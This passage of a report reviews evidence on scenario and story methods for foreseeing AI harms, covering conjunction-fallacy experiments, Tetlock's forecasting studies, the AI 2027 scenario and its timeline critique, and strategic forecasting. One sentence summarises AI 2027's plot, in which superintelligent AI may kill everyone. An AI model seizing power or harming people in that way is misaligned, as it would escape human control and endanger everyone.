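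The stories may not be the only cause of these results. Both story groups saw five extra tutorial slides about using stories to think about harms and benefits, and the discussion group spent longer on the subject. The chatbots may also have mentioned harms that participants then wrote down. The two people who classified the answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact figures are uncertain.

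Zhao and colleagues report a *t* value of 686 for the difference between the first and third groups, which is far too large for a study of 45 people. The test almost certainly treated thousands of computer-generated resamples of the answers as new observations. The difference between 7 types and 17 is still large enough to take seriously, but the study needs to be repeated with more people. Nobody judged how likely or how serious the harms were, so the study is evidence of a wider range of ideas but not of better foresight.

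The exercise was much less successful at producing the kind of harm this report covers. Only three of the 68 harms identified by the discussion group affected society as a whole, two of them cultural and one political. The list of possible harms included broad economic ones, such as job losses, but none appear in any group's results.

The task probably explains this. Participants had to describe who uses the system, what information it receives, what it does and what happens as a result. Someone who follows these instructions will usually describe one system harming one person. If the form had also included a question about what would happen if every university used the system, some people might have realised that thousands of students who hide their distress could miss out on help at the same time, and that official figures might then understate depression.

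Zhao and colleagues also repeated the study with 150 simulated participants, played by a language model. The answers again became more varied with stories and discussion. But cultural harms made up 18% of the answers in the simulated discussion group, compared with 3% among real people. Simulated participants therefore aren't a reliable substitute for real people in studying which harms people would think of.

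### A hundred people writing alone

A larger study, *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), explicitly asked 106 people in the United States to write short stories about how personal chatbots might affect individuals and society, for better or worse. Each story needed a setting, characters and a plot that led to some effect, and had to be at least 1,000 characters long (roughly 170 words). The writers of the best tenth earned a $2 bonus. The researchers disabled pasting into the text box to discourage people from letting ChatGPT write the stories. Afterwards, the writers explained why the effects in their stories mattered to them.

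The stories covered a wide range of good and bad effects, including some that might matter only to small groups. The effects people described were related to their background and attitudes to AI. This supports Avin's complaint about fiction, because a few similar authors would probably have missed some of these effects. But the writers had first read a description of chatbots that mentioned errors, bias, privacy and a poor understanding of context, so stories about those problems are weaker evidence of what people would worry about unprompted.

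Asking about society makes this method more likely to reveal emergent harm than a form about one system and one user. But it still produced 106 stories by single authors, and the characters in one story never meet those in another. Every driver in Braess's road network could truthfully write that the new link was the quickest route, and the harm would become visible only when somebody added up the journeys.

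In a second round, each participant could read twenty of the stories and describe a town where all of them come true at once, which would show some of their combined effect. Intelligence Rising already includes a similar step, in which the facilitator has to combine every team's choices into one world at the end of each turn.

### Design fiction and how rarely anyone tests it

Computing researchers have used invented futures in many other studies, often under the names "design fiction" or "speculative design". They make up a technology, or a story about one, and use it to get people talking about what they would want or fear. The invention doesn't have to be likely. Examples include a contraceptive microchip and a stick for sharing smells. Teachers have also used the television series *Black Mirror* to get computing students thinking about ethics.

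*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers of this kind from the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library, all published between January 2015 and January 2025. About two appeared each year until 2020, but 15 appeared in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 of the papers.

Participants often have less influence than the word "participatory" suggests. Experts alone wrote the scenarios in 29 of the papers, and non-experts alone wrote them in 12. In 21 papers, participants were only consulted, for instance by ranking or commenting on ideas that came mostly from experts. Participants controlled the whole process in only five papers. In one of these, ovaHimba people in Namibia and Angola walked through their communities together and discussed which technology would help them.

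The most common aim, in 22 papers, was to learn what people need and value. Ten papers mainly tried to anticipate threats, and four of those were about smart-home devices or virtual and augmented reality. The concerns in these four include children's safety and designs that deceive users, which are again mostly harms that a product causes to the person using it.

Barnett and colleagues identify five aims, but none is to find out whether scenarios help people foresee more, or foresee more accurately. They recorded who evaluated the scenarios in each paper, but these people usually gave their views on an imagined technology, which doesn't test the method. They don't say how many papers did test it. Much of the support they quote is favourable comments from researchers and participants. One participant, for example, said that clients hate how abstract other AI ethics tools are and would love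 this one.

Such comments show that people enjoy the exercise and find it easier to understand. Researchers need a comparison group to show that it works. Zhao and colleagues had one, despite the other weaknesses of their study, but this exercise and Intelligence Rising do not. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising say that players often changed their minds about AI, but they base this on their own impressions during and just after the games. Separate experiments are needed to test whether scenarios also change people's probability estimates.

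Design fiction can deal with shared problems if it starts from something people share. One paper in the review asked Australians with green energy technology at home how they felt about sharing data with their community, and who should be responsible for cutting back on electricity. One household that keeps its air conditioning on during a shortage makes almost no difference, but a whole neighbourhood doing so can overload the supply. Participants in an exercise like this have to think about their neighbours' decisions as well as their own.

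## Experiments on how scenarios change people's judgement

Psychologists and management researchers have measured how scenarios affect people's judgement on subjects such as floods, freight and the future of Canada. Some compared people who read different versions of a story, and others questioned the same people before and after a scenario exercise.

### A flood with a cause

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia in April 1982 to estimate the probability of various events in the following year. Half of the students estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although by the conjunction rule the earthquake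 version can't be more probable, because any flood that fits it is also a flood in North America.

Professionals made the same mistake in July 1982, when Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were analysts from companies, universities or research institutes, and many used scenarios in their work. Each person again saw only one version of a question. The table gives geometric means, which are less affected by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.

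| Event in 1983 | Who answered | Event alone | Event with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% (earthquake in California) |
| US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% (Russian invasion of Poland) |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% (dramatic rise in oil prices) |

Tversky and Kahneman think people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. If an invasion of Poland has a 2% chance, and a break in relations would then have a 20% chance, the chance of both is 0.4%. A forecaster who starts from the 20% may not lower it enough. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that naming a cause made less difference for oil because anyone who imagines Americans using 30% less oil already thinks of a price rise.

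Another of their experiments shows how much the causal link matters. They asked 115 students whether a Mr F., who had taken part in a health survey, was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58% chose it. When the age belonged to an unrelated Mr G., only 29% of another 90 students made the mistake. Both versions had the same amount of detail, but age helps to explain a heart attack only if it belongs to the same man.

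This is a problem for anyone who writes scenarios. In the Citrini memo, nearly every step explains the next. These causal links make the memo useful for studying how a crisis could develop, but they probably also make the crisis seem more likely than it is.

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that, because each group of forecasters saw only one statement, nobody could have misread "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". But this also means that the people who read about Poland may have thought of a danger that the others had overlooked. If so, the story helped, and the mistake was the other group's low estimate for the suspension alone. This explanation doesn't apply to the students who judged Mr F., because they saw both statements.

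Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that something could happen. They object to relying mainly on scenarios to estimate probabilities, partly because a story suits outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps. An outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways may be just as probable, but it is much harder to tell as a story. Harm from many automated decisions may be an outcome like this. People who have read the Production Web may therefore overestimate the chance of that future and underestimate the chance of harm by routes that nobody has written about.

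### Probabilities that add up to 158%

Reading about one possible future can make it seem more likely. A possible remedy is to consider many. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for testing how well experts forecast, tried this by asking experts on Canada and Japan to imagine various ways in which Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open*, a post on his blog Bet On It that Econlib (2006) first published.

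Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should when only one of the outcomes can happen. Afterwards, the experts rated every outcome as more likely, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average. An expert who bet on these probabilities would pay $1.58 for a set of bets that could return at most $1.

Suppose an expert gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. She then imagines four ways it might break up. In one, Quebec leaves, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta moves closer to the United States. Each story seems believable, so she gives each one 12%, which raises the total for a break-up to 48%. But none of the stories prompts her to lower the 80%, so her probabilities add up to 128%.

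The experts who usually forecast best were the most prone to this error. Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas. The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports that hedgehogs did worse than foxes in his long study of 28,000 predictions, especially on long-term questions in their own field. In the scenario exercises, however, foxes who specialised in the topic made the largest errors. Hedgehogs avoided the error because they dismissed the odder possibilities. Foxes took these possibilities seriously, and specialists presumably also knew enough to fill in convincing details.

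The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence than the total of 158%, which is wrong whatever happens to Canada. The exercise covered only two topics, and an event that didn't happen may still have been quite likely. In 1995, for example, Quebec voted to stay in Canada by only 50.6% to 49.4%. Caplan doesn't say how many experts took part or give a total for Japan, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

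The result also matters for the argument that many improbable stories can add up to a probable kind of harm. Someone who judges twenty such stories one at a time, each with a true chance of 1%, might find them all believable, give each 3%, and get a total of 60% instead of 20%.

Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, suggest that several scenarios with different causes could make people less confident in any single one. This is compatible with Tetlock's result, because a group with several scenarios may stop believing that one particular scenario will happen and still overestimate the scenarios' combined probability.

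### Freight experts in different futures

Consultants recommend scenarios to reduce overconfidence, but two early experiments on whether they work had opposite results. In one, business students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, suggesting that they had become less confident. In the other, psychology students who used scenarios were more confident than a control group about forecasts fifty years ahead. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments on what happens when experts use scenarios for real decisions. The experiments took place at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency in the United States.

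Each organisation had to choose investments to meet freight needs over the next 30 years, such as roads and railway lines. It invited company executives, government planners and other experts to a one-day workshop. The experiments at the state department and the port went as follows:

1. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the organisation should make each investment and how confident they were.
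2. The researchers assigned the experts at random to one of several scenarios, while making sure that each scenario had a similar mix of professions.
3. The experts read their scenario, watched a video about it and discussed it in a group. Each then divided 100 points among the investments, using poker chips, and vetoed between one and three that would be wasteful in that future.
4. They answered the original questions again.
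5. All the groups met, watched the videos for every scenario and compared their results.
6. They answered the questions a third time.

Overall confidence barely changed. At the state department, the experts were highly certain of 158 of their 343 judgements before the workshop and of 157 at the end. At the port, average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814, where 1 means certainty.

Individual judgements changed more than these averages show. By the end of the workshop, 55% of judgements at the state department and 69% at the port had changed, either in the advice or in the confidence behind it. At the state department, support for the investments fell from 80% of judgements to 73%, although the experts were as confident as before.

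The direction of the changes depended on the scenario. When experts at the port changed their minds about an investment after working with one scenario, they became more favourable 47% of the time and less favourable 53% of the time. The favourable share rose to 63% for investments that their group had found useful in its scenario, and the unfavourable share rose to 69% for investments that the group had found wasteful.

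Experts who were certain at the start changed only about 36% of their judgements after one scenario, perhaps partly because their confidence was already at the top of the scale and couldn't rise.

There was no control group, because the organisations wanted advice from everyone they had invited. People often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, so some of the changes would have occurred without any scenario. The pattern in the changes is more convincing, but Phadnis and colleagues used the experts' own votes to decide which investments were useful in a scenario. Someone who had come to like a railway line during the discussion would have given it more chips and then also recommended it in the questionnaire, so the change may be due to the discussion as much as to the scenario.

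At the federal agency, 27 experts considered 13 types of infrastructure. For each type, they could recommend anything from building specific projects to setting money aside without choosing projects yet. They chose specific projects 65% of the time before seeing several scenarios and 50% of the time afterward. Their support for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

This finding is the most useful for planners, because flexible plans are valuable when nobody knows which future will come. But half of the choices were still for the least flexible option. The questionnaire also described how flexible each option was, so some experts may have guessed which answer suited a workshop about uncertainty.

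### Forty-five minutes of training

Nobody can yet tell whether the freight experts gave better advice, because their plans covered 30 years. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers and others, could measure accuracy within months. It competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, with questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012.

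*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) describes an experiment in the first year of a forecasting tournament, which began in September 2011. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. Probability training taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average estimates from different sources and watch for overconfidence. Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, and some worked in teams.

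The tournament used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. Lower scores are better. The table shows simple averages across the three ways of working, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Time of forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
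|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Over the whole year, people with probability training forecast better than people with scenario training, who did better than people with none. Both differences were statistically significant. By the averages in the table, scenario training cut the error by about 9% in the first week but by only 1–2% later, possibly because imagining different futures helps most when there is little news to go on. Probability training cut it by 11–14% throughout. These averages are only a rough guide because, unlike the whole-year comparison, they don't correct for volunteers choosing which questions to answer.

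The benefit of scenario training doesn't necessarily contradict Tetlock's results for Canada, because the training included warnings not to predict too much change and not to let the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%. The Canada experts had made that second mistake. The experiment doesn't show whether the scenarios or the warnings helped more.

The project also did not repeat the comparison. It later merged the two kinds of training into one, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). Forecasters who explained their reasoning could record which parts of the merged training they had used. Comparing the event with similar past events was the only part associated with significantly better forecasts.

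Past events are a poor guide to surprises, however. One question in the first year was whether a deadly clash involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, based on how often such clashes had occurred, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. Teams with training scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 for untrained people working alone. Forecasts of 15% and 19% every day would have received about the same scores, respectively.

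One bad result is no reason to abandon the method, since events with a 15% probability should happen about one time in seven. But if such an event could ruin an organisation, the organisation has to prepare for it even if the 15% forecast is correct.

### "Plausible", "probable" and "surprising"

Scenario planners ask what is plausible instead of what is probable because they want people to consider extreme outcomes. In September 2021, Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether this choice of word makes a difference. They recruited 264 people with university degrees through the website Prolific and gave them a short lesson in scenario planning. The participants then worked through part of stage 4 of the standard method, in which planners choose extreme outcomes.

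Each participant saw a diagram of the forces that affect Covid-19 deaths in England, such as immunity from vaccines and how much people mix, and another for British house prices. They also saw two versions of each diagram, one leading to a high figure and one to a low figure. At the time, there were 2,989 deaths a month and the median house price was £264,244. Participants then estimated a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for house prices in August 2022.

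The wording of the request was the main difference between the groups. Some people had to give "probable" high and low values, some "plausible" ones and some "surprising" ones. These were the average answers:

| Word in the question | Deaths, low | Deaths, high | House price, low | House price, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 1,500 | 6,600 | £232,000 | £307,000 |
| Plausible | 1,500 | 8,900 | £222,000 | £313,000 |
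| Surprising | 1,800 | 26,900 | £191,000 | £385,000 |

The gap between the high and low house prices was about £76,000 with "probable", £91,000 with "plausible" and £193,000 with "surprising". The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was barely statistically significant for house prices and was not significant for Covid-19 deaths.

The experiment does not quite support Derbyshire and colleagues' conclusion that people treat "plausible" and "probable" as synonyms. The "plausible" range was wider on both topics, and the experiment was designed to detect medium-sized differences, so it could easily have missed a small one. But any such difference is small compared with the effect of asking for something surprising.

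The house-price figures are also much better evidence for that effect than the Covid-19 figures. Among the half of participants who saw a simple diagram for Covid-19, a few gave enormous answers, which pulled the average "surprising" high value up to 41,095 deaths. Among the half who saw a more complex diagram, the averages were nearly the same, at 12,610 with "surprising" and 12,012 with "plausible".

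In a questionnaire at the end, participants rated how well eleven statements described the word they had worked with. People in the "surprising" group treated the statements about probability and plausibility as similar. People in the other two groups partly separated them and, for example, associated a compelling story more with plausibility than with likelihood. Many people therefore seem to know that the words differ, but they don't use the difference much when they choose a number.

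This undercuts one of the main reasons for preferring plausibility, that it frees people from the past. Participants who choose similar numbers for both words are still relying on the past. The effect carries through the rest of the method because the grid and all four stories depend on the extremes from stage 4. For example, a city transport office where the average commute takes 30 minutes might choose 25 and 35 minutes as its plausible extremes, and none of its stories would prepare it for a commute of an hour.

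As a remedy, Derbyshire and colleagues propose asking for surprising values in stage 4, which takes no extra work and changes only one word. This should help groups that want to avoid being caught unprepared, but it doesn't make anyone a better forecaster. Derbyshire and colleagues measured how wide the ranges were, not how often they contained the right answer or whether people made better plans with them. A wider range will contain the right answer more often even if the person who gave it knows nothing about the subject.

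The participants also worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas a real scenario workshop involves a group and can last several days. Other group members might talk someone out of a surprising figure or suggest a more extreme one.

The complexity of the diagrams made no significant difference, which is disappointing for the study of emergent harm. Derbyshire and colleagues had expected diagrams with more forces and links to produce wider ranges. They chose epidemics and house prices because reinforcing feedback can make both grow very quickly. Each infected person can infect several others, and rising prices attract buyers who expect further rises. The researchers suggest that two effects of complexity may have cancelled out. Some people may have followed the links to a more extreme result, while others may have lost track and fallen back on what they already knew.

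If so, people need to work out how large a feedback loop's effect could be, as well as draw the loop. Drivers on Braess's road could calculate in a few lines of arithmetic that their trips will take 80 minutes, which they couldn't learn from a map of the new link.

### Reading one story and planning with several

Almost none of the experiments in this section were about AI. Of the subjects they covered, epidemics and house prices are the closest to the harms in scenarios about automated decisions, since both depend on what many separate people do. Kokotajlo warns that the tournament's questions were mostly about world politics within a year or so, and that comparisons with similar past events may be less useful for advanced AI. Vivid stories could affect judgements about AI more than judgements about floods, because readers have less experience of AI to check them against, but these experiments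 didn't test that.

Before reading a vivid story, people can guard against being swayed by it by writing down how likely they think its outcome is, for any reason. Suppose a reader gives US unemployment a 4% chance of passing 10% by June 2028, then reads the Citrini memo and feels that its story has an 8% chance of coming true. One of the two numbers has to change, because the memo's story is only one way unemployment could get that high. She should raise the 4% if the memo describes a danger she had never considered, or lower the 8% if it only made a familiar danger easier to picture. Investors who sold shares after reading the memo in February 2026 had to make the same distinction in much less time.

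Counting cases may also help, because Tversky and Kahneman found that people make the conjunction error much less often when they think about numbers of cases instead of percentages. The reader could imagine 1,000 versions of the next two years, estimate in how many of them unemployment passes 10%, and then estimate how many of those follow the memo's plot. The second number can't be larger than the first, which is much easier to see with counts.

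The freight experiments suggest that a story may also change which remedies a reader favours. Someone who has just read the Citrini memo may want a tax on AI computing, while someone who has just read Critch's scene about skipped board meetings may want stricter rules for company boards. Before supporting either remedy, a reader could ask whether it would still be a good idea if the other story came true.

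Groups that use several scenarios can avoid some of these problems if the scenarios really differ. Wright and Goodwin warn that an exercise can strengthen people's existing beliefs if all the scenarios come from those beliefs. Versions 1a and 1b of the Production Web would be a poor pair because they share nearly all their assumptions. The Citrini memo and Bloch's rival story about a boom would be a better pair because they start from the same progress in AI but differ on what follows.

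As in the freight workshops, the group could give each scenario to a different subgroup before everyone discusses them together. It should also decide what the exercise is for. If the aim is to prepare for trouble, the group should ask what would surprise its members and look for plans that still work in most of the scenarios. If it also wants probabilities, it should list outcomes that can't happen together, add "none of these", and check that the probabilities add up to 100%.

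When the probabilities add up to more than 100%, a group can quickly correct them by dividing each one by the same amount. If the total is 158%, an outcome at 40% falls to about 25%. But this assumes that the group has exaggerated every probability by the same proportion. Tetlock's experts spent their time on how Canada might break up, so a group like theirs should start by cutting the probabilities of the futures it has described in most detail.

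## Joining scenarios to probability forecasts

Rescaling a group's probabilities so that they add up to 100% corrects the numbers after the scenarios are written. Scenario writers can also include dated forecasts in the story and check them as the dates pass. The best-known attempt for AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025. The project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, also wrote the 2019 review of evidence from the Good Judgment Project.

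### A best guess in story form

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that is especially good at AI research, so that it can stay ahead of its American rivals and China. Each system helps to build the next. During 2027, the AI advances from doing all of the company's coding to being superintelligent. It automates the whole economy within a year or two, and whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do.

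Kokotajlo had tried something similar in 2021 with *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, it later read like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. For the sequel, *AI 2027*, his team used extrapolated trends, wargames and expert feedback, according to a summary Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The team also published research supplements that forecast computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, AI systems' goals and security, as listed in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*.

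Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the events were his best guess at what would happen, and that Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. Deciding on the events first keeps the author from changing the forecast to suit the plot. But readers still tend to find an outcome more likely once a story explains what caused it.

Unlike most scenarios, which planners don't offer as their best guess, *AI 2027* is partly a forecast. But its authors did not think superhuman AI would probably arrive by 2027. When they published it, Kokotajlo's median date had moved to 2028, his co-authors' medians were later, and Astral Codex Ten described the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning only about one future in five would move as quickly. The authors have said that 2027 was close to the most likely year for most of them.

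A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive and still think it will probably arrive later. Suppose the forecaster gives it a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030, and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2030, and there is an 80% chance that 2027 ends without it. Someone who reads only the title could easily miss this distinction.

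### The curve behind the date

The supplement on timelines estimates when AI will do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. titotal (2025), who also wrote "Slopworld 2035", examined the supplement's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal objects most strongly to the shape of one curve.

The curve describes the growth of AI's "time horizon", as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a human researcher an hour. The forecasters started from 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about 40% of the weight to a curve on which the doubling time stays the same, and another 40% to one on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On the faster curve, the time horizon after *t* months is

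*H*(*t*) = 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58)

The 45 months is the limit that the sum of the doubling times, 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 and so on, approaches as the number of doublings grows. The table compares the two curves before the model's separate adjustment for AI speeding up research.

| Months after the start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
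| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The faster curve reaches infinity after 45 months, regardless of what AI could do at the start. According to titotal, when one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for superhuman coders moved to 2035, but the model's most likely date was still mid-2026.

The forecasters allowed for initial doubling times from 2.5 to 9 months, but they treated it as certain that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. Even with an initial doubling time of 9 months, the curve reaches infinity after seven and a half years. Their choice of curve therefore put more than a third of this method's probability before about 2033, almost regardless of what AI could do in 2025.

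As titotal accepts, an equation that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation for a few years. The model also switches to another method once the horizon is long enough. *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland checked the critique for errors, agreed to several changes and later added uncertainty about the 10%. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

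The two curves are nearly the same after a year, so early data could not have shown which was right. That makes the reasons for choosing a curve more important, and titotal is right that the supplement gave weak ones. This criticism of how the forecasters justified their date would still hold if the date turned out to be correct.

### How the authors graded their story

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story with what had happened by then. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* converts each quantitative prediction into a pace. If AI reaches a certain score after nine months in the story but needs twelve in reality, the pace is 75%.

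The average over 15 individual predictions was 75%, but seven of them were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred a figure of about 65%, which gave each category equal weight. They judged that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. For example, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants in 2025, and few people used them. However, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months in the story, while the leading American companies were at most about two months apart.

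The story covers about 33 months, from publication to the end of 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same events would take about 51 months, which moves the end date to around the middle of 2029.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, which may invite leniency, but they chose the harsher average and published every prediction in a spreadsheet. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from the autumn of 2025, was more favorable and put reality only about a month behind the story. In a comment, the AI Futures Project said its own grade might be too harsh because the story had overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers in early 2025. Much of the real progress that year therefore only brought reality up to the story's starting point.

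The table shows repeated revisions to the forecasts. "Automated coding" means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| 2026 | Reality compared with the story | The authors' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| February | About 65% of its pace | Automated coding: median of 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April | No new grade | Automated coding: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
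| August | 70–90% of its pace | Automated coding: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November | AI's effect on the speed of progress is five months ahead | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers: probably 2027 (all) |

The April figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August figures come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which also shows how uncertain the forecasts were. Lifland gave automated coding a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving only after October 2070.

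The November forecasts come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, where the worst possible score is 1.

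METR would not be surprised if the actual total acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, AI's share would be only about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues also used several other methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because much of the data comes from one company, and some of it consists of employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

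All these forecasts assume that companies don't deliberately slow down. Lifland and colleagues call for such a slowdown because they think nobody is on track to align AI of this kind. If companies take their advice, the forecasts will no longer apply, and nobody will learn whether they were right.

The numbers made the story much easier to learn from, because Lifland and Kokotajlo could say how far reality lagged behind it and readers could watch them change their minds in both directions. But the February 2026 grade was a poor guide to the rest of the year. It led them to push the expected date back by more than a year, and they had reversed most of that change by November.

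### The superforecasters were too slow

Forecasters who don't write stories have also done badly on AI. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on world politics, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen.

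Some of the misses were large:

- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July.
- Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It did so in April.
- Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September.
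- In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

Todd had given the last of these only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". He thinks many of his forecasts were too low because AI had started to improve faster in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether this would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This compromise is sensible and similar to what the Good Judgment Project taught its forecasters, but it produces forecasts that are too low when the faster trend continues.

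These misses are correlated, because revenue, test scores and time horizons all rise faster if AI improves faster. One mistaken belief about the pace of AI progress could produce most of them, so they are weaker evidence against superforecasters than they seem. Superforecasters may well do better on questions about how governments and voters respond to AI, which resemble the questions on which they earned their reputation.

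*AI 2027* did better than most of these forecasts. But its authors already expected fast progress, so its success doesn't show that writing a story made them more accurate. It also underestimated the pace of some developments. In the story, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, whereas Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP. This matters for scenarios of social harm because it shows that AI can improve much faster than expected without the economy changing as quickly. Someone who took a high FrontierMath score as a sign that mass layoffs were close would have been wrong in 2026.

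### From a link in a story to a dated question

J. Peter Scoblic, who studies strategic foresight, and Philip Tetlock proposed a more systematic combination in *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 article in Foreign Affairs. Planners first imagine several very different long-term futures. They then look for near-term events that would indicate which of these is emerging and turn them into a cluster of resolvable questions. Forecasters give probabilities for the questions, and policymakers watch how the probabilities change. Nobody has to estimate the probability of a whole scenario, as Tetlock's experts on Canada did when their probabilities totaled 158%.

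In 2026, the research institute RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus published a more detailed version called integrated strategic forecasting. The list below applies it to one link in "The Great Agentic Cascade", in which a failure at one cloud firm spreads to its rivals. The government ministry and the question are invented.

1. **Scope.** The people who will use the results agree on the subject and the period. A ministry wants to know whether cloud failures could spread between companies by the end of 2028.
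2. **Scenarios.** The group writes several, as in ordinary scenario planning. In one, rival firms lock out the stranded customers, as in Lichfield's story. In another, they have enough spare servers for everyone.
3. **Drivers and signals.** The group breaks each scenario down into drivers, the forces behind it, and then into signals that people could observe. One driver is how many companies let AI agents switch them to another provider. A possible signal is a cloud firm whose service suffers because a rival has failed.
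4. **Questions.** The group turns signals into resolvable questions and keeps those whose answers would be most useful. One could be, "Will Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud publish a report in 2027 that blames at least 30 minutes of degraded service on customers arriving from another provider?"
5. **A map.** The group arranges the questions by signal and driver, which shows where it has many questions and where it has none.
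6. **Feedback.** As forecasts change and answers come in, the group revises the scenarios, especially after a surprise.
7. **Repetition.** It briefs the policymakers in time for their next plan or budget, and starts again.

The most useful questions are those whose answers differ between scenarios, as with the Citrini memo's markers. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 20% chance that failures spread easily. It also thinks a report like the one in step 4 has a 50% chance of appearing if they do and a 5% chance if they don't. The overall chance of such a report should then be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%.

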